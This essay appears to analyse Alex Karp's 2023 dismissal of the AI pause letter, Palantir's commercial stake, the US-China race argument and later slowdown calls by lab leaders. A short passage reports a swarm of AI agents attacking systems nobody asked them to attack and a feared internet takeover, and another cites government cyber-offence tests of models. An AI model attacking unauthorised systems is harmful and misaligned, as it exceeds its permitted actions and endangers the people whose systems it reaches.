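# Alex Karp's dismissal of the 2023 calls for an AI pause

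## The pause letter and what Karp said about it in 2023

Alex Karp is co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language). Within weeks, thousands of researchers and executives had signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Karp opposed the idea from April onwards. In June he told the BBC that many of those who wanted a pause did so because they had no product, and that the West's adversaries would use the time to get ahead.

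### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known here as the pause letter. Fortune (2023) named the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, among the institute's co-founders. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. The letter is dated 22 March. GBH (2023), a Boston broadcaster, reported its publication on Wednesday 29 March, after an embargoed copy had leaked onto social media.

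The signatories' main request was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months.

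The signatories wrote that they were not calling for "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted research to turn towards making existing systems safer and more accurate. The institute added in its FAQs that existing products could stay on the market, and that the pause would bind only the "very small pool of actors" able to train models "more powerful than GPT-4". Nobody had an exact definition of that phrase, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. A pause might then cover every run above some threshold.

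Published signature counts vary widely. Fortune reported just over 1,100 on the first day. Two days later the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. Wright's total of 1,800 in *The leading light in Kyiv's fight against war crimes* (Daily Telegraph, 22 April) was therefore well out of date, or perhaps mistook the number of chief executives for the whole. CNBC reported over 31,000 by June, and Karp (2023) gave a figure above 33,000 in a New York Times essay in late July. The institute's page has since shown 31,810. The institute had trouble with false signatures in the first days and may have removed more names later, though that is a guess.

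### Palantir and its AI platform

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wondered whether PayPal's anti-fraud software could help find terrorists, and he set up Palantir after the attacks of September 2001. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor. Thiel had met Karp at Stanford and asked him to run the company. Karp has a doctorate in German philosophy, no engineering background and, by his own description, progressive politics. Wright reported that customers had used Palantir's software to spot rogue traders at JP Morgan, fix manufacturing problems at Airbus and cut waiting lists in Britain's National Health Service, and that the Ukrainian army was using it to target Russian tanks and artillery. The company refuses to do business with Russia or China. Palantir (2023) reported revenue of $289 million from governments and $236 million from commercial customers in the first quarter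 of 2023.

On 7 April, nine days after the press first reported the pause letter, Karp announced the Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, which connects language models to a customer's own data and operations. A user types a question or an order in ordinary language, and the software draws on the customer's records to answer or act on it. The Stack's *Palantir's CEO* (2023) described a demonstration in which a military operator used a chatbot to send out a reconnaissance drone, draw up alternative battle plans and jam the enemy's signals. Fortune's *Peter Thiel's Palantir is seeing 'unprecedented' demand for its military A.I* (2023) gave a civilian example, in which a manufacturer used AIP before a hurricane to decide which orders to speed up, delay or cancel. The first customers were due to receive the platform that May.

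Palantir did not build the language models inside AIP. McKay, in *Palantir Announces Artificial Intelligence Platform for Enterprise and Military Use*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's BERT as examples of models it could use. *Integrated AI*, a report on Palantir's military software, lists three that appeared on the control panel in the April demonstration, Google's FLAN-T5, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and Databricks' Dolly. Palantir still depended on outside models in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) described access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as an input that Palantir's core product could not work without.

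The pause, as its supporters wrote it, would have delayed stronger models that Palantir could use in AIP. Palantir could still have sold AIP, since GPT-4 and weaker models would have stayed available.

### First responses, April and May

Karp first answered the pause letter in the same company letter that announced AIP. *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare & AI dangers* (Savitz, 2023) quotes him as writing that some people had called for a pause, "hoping perhaps that our adversaries will join us in considered reflection". He did not share that hope, and wrote that "we will not stand still while our adversaries move ahead" (Clark, 2023, *Import AI 330*). Yet he also acknowledged that the risks to individual rights, and perhaps to physical safety, were "significant and apparent to most", and he speculated that consciousness might emerge from a sufficiently complex system.

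Two weeks later, in the Daily Telegraph interview, he was more conciliatory. Wright reported that Karp agreed with the signatories that AI might pose profound risks, and that he would be "the first person arguing for a pause" if the West had no adversaries. But, he said, "We cannot afford to disarm." He also acknowledged that although language models could reason across enormous sets of data, "the ability to interrogate the results is still pretty bad", and he thought improving it would be the key to getting value from them.

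The shareholder letter of 8 May has more to do with sales and regulation. *Palantir expects to turn profit every quarter in 2023 after upbeat Q1*, a Reuters report (Mehta, 2023), quoted Karp calling interest in AIP "unlike anything we have seen". In the passage that The Stack reproduced, Karp argued that how far democracies restrict AI would depend on whether the software industry could "construct the guardrails that both constrain their use and harness their power". He added that undemocratic governments would not let such moral considerations hold them back. The passages that The Stack, Reuters and Palantir's press release quoted from the letter do not mention the call for a pause, although the remark about undemocratic governments plainly bears on it. On a call with analysts the same day, Karp described the technology, used correctly and safely, as "a weapon that will allow you to win".

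### The BBC interview

Karp made the remark about products on 8 June on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. The two main accounts differ on how many of the pause's supporters he meant. The BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West* reported him as saying that only those with "no products" wanted a pause. CNBC quoted him at greater length as saying that "many of the people asking for a pause" were doing so "because they have no product".

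CNBC's version is the better guide to what Karp said. The BBC's article puts the word "only" outside the quotation marks, so it is part of the reporter's summary. The BBC also seems to have tidied his speech, printing "the question is do we stay ahead" where CNBC has "There's only a question of do we stay ahead". The clumsier sentence sounds more like live radio. CNBC's article circulated through a repost on Newsio, and The News International's *Palantir chief opposes letter to pause development of AI* printed the same "many of the people" wording. The newspaper credited CNBC, so its article confirms what CNBC published but is not independent evidence of what was said on air.

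A single pause supporter with a successful AI product would disprove the claim with "only", but the claim with "many" would hold as long as a good number of others fit the description. "Many" is also hard to test because it is vague and Karp named nobody. CNBC's reporter presented the remark in the context of the pause letter, but neither outlet quoted Karp saying that he meant its signatories in particular, and by June others were calling for a slowdown too.

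Karp explained the no-product claim in one sentence: "people who have nothing to offer want to study AI". He then made the race argument, that rivals would keep building during a pause and so take the lead in commerce and on the battlefield. When the interviewer asked whether he wanted a Cold War-style arms race, Karp replied that one was already under way and that "we're ahead". He thought the most important event in that race was the use of AI in war, which mattered more than language models such as GPT-4.

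Neither report mentions him conceding any danger in the technology. In April he had twice said that worries about it had substance, but readers who know his view only from this interview would think he considered them baseless.

### The essay and the Senate statement

On 25 July The New York Times printed Karp's guest essay "Our Oppenheimer Moment", his fullest treatment of the subject that year. The essay compares the choice over advanced AI with the one that faced the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Karp wrote that even the people who build language models do not understand how or why they work, and that concerns about developing them further were "not unjustified", since the software could help to deploy lethal weapons. But he called the suggestion to halt development "misguided".

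"Halt" is a stronger word than the signatories used. Karp accurately described their request as a six-month pause on more advanced AI. But he set it beside a Time magazine essay whose author expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth, and then argued against stopping "these technologies" as a whole. A reader could easily think the pause letter had asked for a complete stop.

In the essay, Karp also gave a different account of motives and did not repeat the no-product claim. He suggested that some attempts to rein in language models "may be driven by a distrust of the public", and urged scepticism towards "the elites of Silicon Valley", who he said had spent years presenting software as humanity's salvation and now wanted to pause vital research. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because people with nothing to sell are mostly not the people who grew rich selling software.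 Karp offered no evidence for either. He disclosed his own interest, writing that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that the company's interests and those of the United States were "fundamentally aligned".

Karp asked for technical barriers and regulation instead of a halt, to limit the ability of AI programs to connect themselves without human direction to systems such as electrical grids, defence and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wanted better tools for people and algorithms to work together, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator".

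Karp's last statement of the year, dated 6 December, was written for a US Senate forum on AI and national security. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Karp (2023) told the senators, "We cannot pause our efforts". He argued that a pause would be unwise, because adversaries did not have the same reservations, and impossible, because the age of AI had already arrived. The second reason was new, and he did not develop it. He also warned that without proper legal and ethical standards, AI's "inherent dangers" might outweigh its benefits.

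His proposals here were more detailed than in July. He argued that people should keep oversight of AI wherever lives are at stake, and that the armed forces should keep testing models under realistic conditions. He wanted rules to differ by sector because the most important risks come from particular uses; general standards might be necessary but would not be nearly enough. He also made requests that would have helped Palantir directly. He asked for the share of the defence budget for AI to rise from about 0.2% to 1%, or from $1.8 billion to $8.42 billion, and suggested that Congress require the Department of Defense to buy AI software from commercial suppliers whenever a suitable product exists.

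Karp and the signatories both wanted regulation, but at different stages. The signatories wanted checks on the training of new models, before anyone knew what those models could do, while Karp wanted guardrails on what a finished model may connect to, in which industry, and under whose supervision. Palantir was already selling such controls. Fortune reported in May that the company's AIP video emphasised each customer's control over the models' access to its data and over the actions they may take for their users. Karp's advice may still be good, but it would have cost his company little, and none of his specific proposals would have slowed the training of a successor to GPT-4.

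## The claim that pause advocates had no products

The claim that pause advocates had no products is easiest to defend as a point about competition. In March 2023 the signatories proposed a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI already had. OpenAI would have had to stop training stronger models, while a company with a weaker model, or none, could have kept training until it matched GPT-4. Such a company would gain from a pause even if AI were safe, so its call for one is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

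### How far a motive should discount a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the next models will be dangerous, and then hears somebody call for a pause. The listener should ask how likely that call would be if the models were dangerous, and how likely it would be if they were safe. Multiplying the prior odds (1 to 4) by the ratio of those two probabilities gives the new odds. The numbers in the table are invented.

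| Who calls for the pause | Chance of the call if AI is dangerous | Chance of the call if AI is safe | Listener's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that only wants to catch up | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| A rival that wants to catch up and also worries about safety | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A researcher with little to gain | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| A market leader that would lose by a pause | 30% | 2% | 79% |

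The first rival's call was equally likely either way, so it should not change the estimate. Karp was in effect treating many pause supporters like that rival. But people with something to gain can also be worried, and the second rival's call should still change the estimate a little.

A speaker's interests are a reason to discount a claim only if listeners have to take the speaker's word for it. The signatories made arguments that can be checked. They argued, for example, that nobody, including the developers, could understand or reliably control the newest models. Whether that is true does not depend on what any signatory stood to gain, and Karp accepted much of it in his July essay. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of signatories, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own.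 Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." He worked for Microsoft, which had just built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, so a lack of products cannot explain his answer.

Still, an open letter depends heavily on readers' trust in its signatories. Most readers could not judge the technical claims in this one, and Struckman and Kupiec credit the experts' signatures with giving it the credibility that made it famous. It was therefore fair of Karp to ask what the signatories stood to gain.

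### The signatories

Elon Musk fits Karp's description better than any other well-known signatory. He incorporated an AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter. He announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, to a first group of users in November. In xAI's own tests, that version scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the pause would have held back OpenAI but not Grok. But Musk had been calling AI dangerous since at least 2014, which suggests xAI was at most part of his reason for signing.

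Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, signed too. His company sold access to the image generator Stable Diffusion, so his signature refutes the BBC's "only" version of the remark, but not the argument about competition. Stability's first language models, released that April, were far weaker than GPT-4, and the company had much the same reason as xAI to want OpenAI to pause. Victoria Krakovna is a better counterexample. She was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a pause would have restrained her employer. However, she had also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, so she was not a typical employee.

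Company heads responded roughly as Karp's claim would predict. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Mollman (2023) reported that week, in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. But their refusals should also be given less weight, since a company with a leading product would probably turn down a pause whether or not AI was dangerous. Refusing also did not mean that they saw no danger. The BBC noted in its report on Karp that the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind had warned in May that AI could lead to human extinction.

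Russell and Yoshua Bengio, academics and two of the most eminent signatories, had no AI product to sell, so Karp's words fit them in that narrow sense. But Karp said that people wanted a pause *because* they had no product, and neither man was building a rival to GPT-4 that needed six months to catch up. They did have a smaller interest, since the signatories also asked for public money for safety research, which academics would receive. Lacking a product also did not set the signatories apart, because so few organisations could train such models that almost any large group, for or against a pause, would have been mostly people without a product.

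### What early signatories gave as their reasons

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned early signatories for a study they wrote for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory associated with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The respondents included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company chief executives.

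Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a small research firm, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter and signed anyway. Most did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. They wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and their worries ranged from disinformation and lost jobs to the concentration of power in a few companies.

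This counts against Karp in a way that Struckman and Kupiec do not mention. Someone who signs to catch up during a pause must think a pause might happen. If hardly any of these signatories thought so, the catch-up motive makes little sense for them, although a business could still have gained from publicity or later regulation.

The study is decent evidence that many signatories had noncommercial motives, but it cannot show how common commercial ones were. About three-quarters of the emails produced nothing, MIT is over-represented, and the paper acknowledges "unabashed sampling bias". None of the questions listed on the study's forms concerns commercial interests. The interviewees also approved how the paper presented them, and anyone who had signed for business reasons would have had little reason to say so.

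No signatory seems to have answered Karp by name, but some had come close to answering the general charge when they spoke to Struckman and Kupiec before his BBC interview. They thought money was distorting the judgement of the companies that did have products. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, objected to companies seeking profit by deploying systems they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering". Vardi valued the letter as a public statement, some of it from industry, that AI was "too important to leave it to the free market". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan was milder. He did not think the companies wanted to do harm, but thought each was afraid to slow down because it did not trust the others to do the same.

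### Palantir's own stake

Karp had a great deal to gain if AI development continued. Speaking to analysts in May 2023 about demand for AIP, he said, "We are reorganizing our efforts aggressively to capitalize." Fortune reported that Palantir's shares rose as much as 21% the next day. His BBC interview coincided with news of extra Palantir investment in Britain. In the longer run, the company wanted to become the "default operating system across the US government", a phrase Wright found in a 2020 regulatory filing.

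In spring 2023, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was one of three expert witnesses at a Senate hearing on how the Department of Defense could use AI and limit its risks. According to *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, a report by the news site Pirate Wires, the senators discussed the pause letter there. So Palantir was advising some of the senators who would have had to vote on a government moratorium.

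A man in Karp's position would probably have opposed a pause whether or not it was a good idea, so by his own standard his opposition is weak evidence about the merits. Meyer (2023) made a similar complaint in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, the day after the Oppenheimer essay appeared. He warned readers to "beware the power of self-interest" among those who wanted closer links between the armed forces and the technology industry. He pointed out that the venture capital firm of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who also opposed a pause, had invested in a military AI company. Self-interest does not refute the race argument or the signatories' arguments, and readers can judge the race argument on the evidence about China.

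Karp had anticipated the objection in the essay by saying that Palantir's interests and the country's were aligned. If so, his stake would do no harm, since whatever was good for Palantir would be good for the United States. His evidence was that Palantir had never worked in Russia, so it did not have to pull out after the invasion of Ukraine. That counts in the company's favour, because it gave up possible revenue. But it has no bearing on whether stronger language models should have arrived six months later, and a critic would dispute that the two interests were aligned on that question. Musk or Mostaque could likewise have replied that their interests were aligned with humanity's.

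### The leaders call for a slowdown

In June 2023, Karp attributed the calls for caution to their advocates' lack of products, but in July he attributed them to elites' distrust of the public. In early September 2026, in a conversation with the US commerce secretary, he blamed "a certain company" for "doing a doom message every day" and frightening people. According to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026), he acknowledged that the message had "elements of truth" but thought the exaggeration was causing serious political problems.

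He did not name the company, but the most likely candidate is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If he meant Anthropic, the June 2023 explanation could hardly apply, because Palantir was itself distributing Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the Department of Defense used Claude mainly through Palantir.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar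 but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Dario Amodei proposed three steps that did not include a halt to training: placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, agreeing on limits to the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Musk responded with "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees the company was considering slowing down. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) also listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter.

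All four men had leading products, so the claim that pause advocates had no products cannot explain this call. The call also makes the claim look weaker for 2023, because Musk wanted a pause when he had no chatbot and a slowdown when he had one. His view did not follow his commercial position the way Karp's explanation requires.

Amodei's record fits the claim even less well. In March 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI and stood to gain from a pause at GPT-4's level, yet he did not sign the letter calling for one. He came to support slowing down only when Anthropic was ahead. He still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

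### Critics make the opposite charge

One would also expect that record from a leader who wanted to protect his position, and critics soon accused Amodei of doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but still did not want the industry to regulate itself.

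David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, was more dismissive. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." The day after the essay appeared, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He opposed a system of government approval and preferred to discipline them through product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes.

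In November Amodei proposed legislation for frontier labs that included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

The charge has some force. In the invented table, the strongest evidence of danger comes from a company that calls for a slowdown against its own interest, but Amodei did not claim to be doing that. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every leading company slows down together, each can keep selling its existing products, and a newcomer faces more rules as it nears the frontier. His call is therefore weaker evidence than if Anthropic expected to lose by it. But rules for frontier labs apply first to the labs already there, including Anthropic.

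Sacks's challenge to slow down without conditions is a better test of sincerity than speculation about motives. Amodei answered in September that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's help. That explains why he wanted the government involved, but not why Anthropic could not begin alone. By the end of November it had begun, in a small way. Amodei announced in a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is not long, but a company that only wanted rules for its competitors would not have needed to delay at all.

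Karp's view of the call, which he gave on CNBC on 17 September, differed from Sacks's. Novak (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability* that Karp said the frontier labs were really leading the government towards nationalising them. He argued that the labs were using their business customers' confidential data to improve their models, and that without nationalisation "every single one of my clients is going to sue". He also thought that a company whose chief executive talks of catastrophic risk faces liability that no investor would accept and only the state could take on. He expressed great respect for Amodei as a businessman. Novak found Karp's argument fairly sensible.

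Karp's theory has little evidence behind it. None of Amodei's three steps is state ownership or a cap on liability. Karp doubted that there would ever be an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, but Anthropic had filed one and was amending it by November. His answer to the objection about Amodei's steps was that in business "people don't say what they want", but if that is true, nothing the labs publish could count against his theory.

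Karp also had an interest in this dispute. Palantir sells AIP partly on the customer's control over its own data, so it benefits when customers fear that the labs are absorbing that data. In July, he had described many of his clients as "enraged" at paying for AI without getting enough value from it, and had urged the administration not to ban open models, which customers can run themselves (Fox Business, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*). By then, Fortune (2026) had reported that Palantir's 20 largest customers brought in an average of $94 million each a year, up 45% in twelve months.

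## Whether a pause would hand the lead to China

Karp's race argument does not depend on anybody's motives, so it needs a separate test. As the BBC and CNBC reported it in June 2023, it runs like this:

1. An AI arms race is already under way.
2. The West is ahead, both commercially and militarily.
3. AI decides battles, as Ukraine's use of Palantir software shows.
4. Adversaries will not stop if the West slows down, because they "cannot afford for us to have this advantage".
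5. So a pause would "cede the lead".

The battlefield evidence concerned Karp's own product. CNBC cited a December 2022 report in The Times that Palantir's AI had made Ukraine's artillery faster, more accurate and deadlier, although its artillery force was smaller than Russia's. Karp had told Wright in April that the war would be "very different" had Russia invested more in such technology. He expected people eventually to see the ability to wage "algorithmic warfare" the way they see having nuclear weapons. Better targeting is an advantage, but Ukraine also had Western weapons and intelligence, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from software.

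Even if the first four statements are true, the fifth does not follow, because the West could pause and stay ahead if its lead were larger than the gains its rivals made during the pause. Neither outlet quotes Karp on how large the lead was.

Karp later described the stakes as higher. In June 2025 he told CNBC that AI was dangerous and that "either we win or China will win", according to Newsio's *Palantir CEO Karp says AI is dangerous* (2025), a repost of CNBC's article. That November he said the United States would have to accept considerable risk, according to the headline of Axios' *U.S. must "absorb a lot of risk" in AI race* (2025). In April 2026 Palantir published 22 points drawn from a book he had co-written. One was that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons, as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some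 cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'* (2026). Karp had used almost the same sentence in his July 2023 essay. In September 2026 he told the US commerce secretary that AI was not entirely good, but that "being left behind is probably the biggest danger now", IANS reported.

In 2023 Karp talked about a lead, which a country can lose and regain, but by 2025 he was talking about a contest with one winner. Losing a few months near the end of the race could be decisive, but lost months would matter much less if the race has no end. Karp does not explain in the quoted remarks what would count as winning.

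### What pause supporters replied

The Future of Life Institute had answered the objection on 31 March 2023, more than two months before Karp's BBC interview. It wrote in its FAQs that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'", implying that the lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety, but it did not estimate the lead. It also argued that nobody "wins" by developing AI that may be uncontrollable.

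Max Tegmark (2023), the institute's co-founder, developed the second point in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. He wrote that "But China!" was the loudest objection to a pause he heard, but he did not believe six months would change the outcome of the geopolitical race. He thought the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, was probably "a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'". He said much the same to Euronews (2024), adding that American companies were also in an arms race with one another, which national safety standards could stop.

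Tegmark's argument is a good reason for everyone to stop, but a weaker reason for one country to stop alone. A country gains nothing by building an uncontrollable system first, but it is no safer if a rival builds it instead. Tegmark seems to have seen this, since he wrote in the same essay that "No player can pause alone." His argument also depends on the next systems being uncontrollable. The models that followed GPT-4 in 2023 did not escape human control, so in hindsight Karp had the stronger case about those six months, though not necessarily about later models.

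In a more recent reply, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that American companies should slow down together even if no deal with China is possible. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If much of China's progress is derived, Chinese labs would also slow down once American labs stopped producing better models to copy.

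### Battlefield software and frontier models

Karp's evidence from Ukraine has little to do with the training runs that the signatories wanted to stop. The Times described Palantir's effect on Ukrainian artillery three months before GPT-4 came out, so the software cannot have needed GPT-4, let alone a successor. Under the pause, Ukraine could have kept using the software and Palantir could have kept improving it. Karp himself said in the BBC interview that military uses mattered more than models like GPT-4, which makes his example a poor argument against pausing work on such models.

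His best answer is that military systems will come to depend on frontier models. In the July essay, he wrote that research on language models could "revolutionize everything from military operations to medicine" and that hard power would be "built on software". This was a forecast in 2023, and by March 2026 the Department of Defense was using Anthropic's Claude, mainly through Palantir. That shows demand for frontier models, but not that they decide battles.

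Cyberattack provides better evidence. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

- **Writing exploits.** Each model received 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. The most serious result is the power to run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.
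- **Attacking a company network.** The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released only a month before Kimi K3, reached step 11.

The network had no active defenders, so these results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded military target. But they show that general-purpose models released only months apart can differ greatly in offensive ability. A halt to frontier training would hold back that ability, so Karp's argument applies much better to a pause in 2026 than to the one proposed in 2023. The results also support the case for a pause, because models that can break into networks on their own are one of the dangers pause supporters fear.

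### How far behind China is

Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cyber tasks it was comparable to an Anthropic model from February, a gap of closer to four months.

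Other reports describe a much smaller gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests, which cover the parts of a website that users see. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

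A gap of 3% and a gap of six months can both be right, because good models all score near the top on easier tests. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of high-school competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Harder, unpublished tests are the better guide because developers cannot train on them. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but CAISI published the scores for each test.

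Estimating the gap in months is also difficult because companies release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equal. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting a trend line to each country's models over comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it. None of these methods accounts for models that companies have built but not yet released.

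The most recent reports differ on whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American one within 93 days but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. A week earlier, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) had reported that the gap might grow to as much as nine months.

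### What a pause would cost

If the United States leads by *L* months and pauses for *P* months while its rival continues at a fraction *r* of its normal speed, the rival makes up *rP* months and the remaining lead is *L − rP*. The table uses CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 and the smallest gap in Epoch AI's record. A negative number means the rival has gone ahead.

| Lead at the start | Rival's speed during the pause | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
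|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Full (*r* = 1) | 2 months | −4 months |
| 8 months | Half (*r* = 0.5) | 5 months | 2 months |
| 4 months | Full (*r* = 1) | −2 months | −8 months |
| 4 months | Half (*r* = 0.5) | 1 month | −2 months |

Whether Karp's conclusion holds depends on the size of the American lead and how much China slows down during a pause. With an eight-month lead, the United States could pause for six months and still be ahead, even if China did not slow down. With a four-month lead, it would fall behind unless China slowed by at least a third.

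For 2023, the formula mildly supports the Future of Life Institute's position. After a six-month pause, Epoch AI's average gap of seven months would have left a lead of one month, and its largest gap would have left eight months. The lead was probably wider than average that spring, since GPT-4 had just come out. But six months was the minimum the signatories asked for. If China had kept working at full speed, a year-long pause would have used up an average lead five months before the pause ended.

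Much depends on *r*, which nobody has measured. Chinese labs could go on distilling the American models already on sale, so *r* might stay close to 1 at first. As they caught up, they would have less to copy and would need their own chips and ideas to go further. The negative numbers in the table therefore probably exaggerate how far China would pull ahead. American policy also affects *r*. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and they think it is comparatively fixable, so the US government could make copying harder while it paused American labs. But *r* could rise above 1 if Beijing saw a pause as an opportunity and put more money and chips into its labs.

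The formula also omits any progress the paused side makes during the pause. A company could still improve its existing models, buy chips and plan its next training run, and might then make up some of the delay quickly.

Company leaders in 2026 called for a slowdown rather than a complete halt. If the leader continues at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the remaining lead is *L − (r − s)P*. Suppose American labs started eight months ahead and worked at half speed for a year. If Chinese labs kept to full speed (*r* = 1), the lead would shrink to two months. If they also fell to half speed, because they had fewer new models to copy, the lead would stay at eight months. With Chinese labs at full speed, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November would shorten the American lead by about a month and a half, even if every American lab did the same.

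### Whether authoritarian states struggle with language models

In April 2023 Karp told Wright that language models were "much harder to build and to wield in authoritarian contexts". He thought Britain and the United States had the rule of law and the ethical frameworks to protect data without too much regulation, and that this would make it easier for them to check and use the models' output. He believed these legal and ethical structures mattered more than money and gave the West a "structural advantage".

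This claim is hard to reconcile with his race argument. If China found language models much harder to build, it would need a long time to catch up, and a six-month pause would do the West little harm. The institute could have quoted Karp in support of its answer. But every Chinese success since has weakened his claim about authoritarian states and made his warning about a pause more credible.

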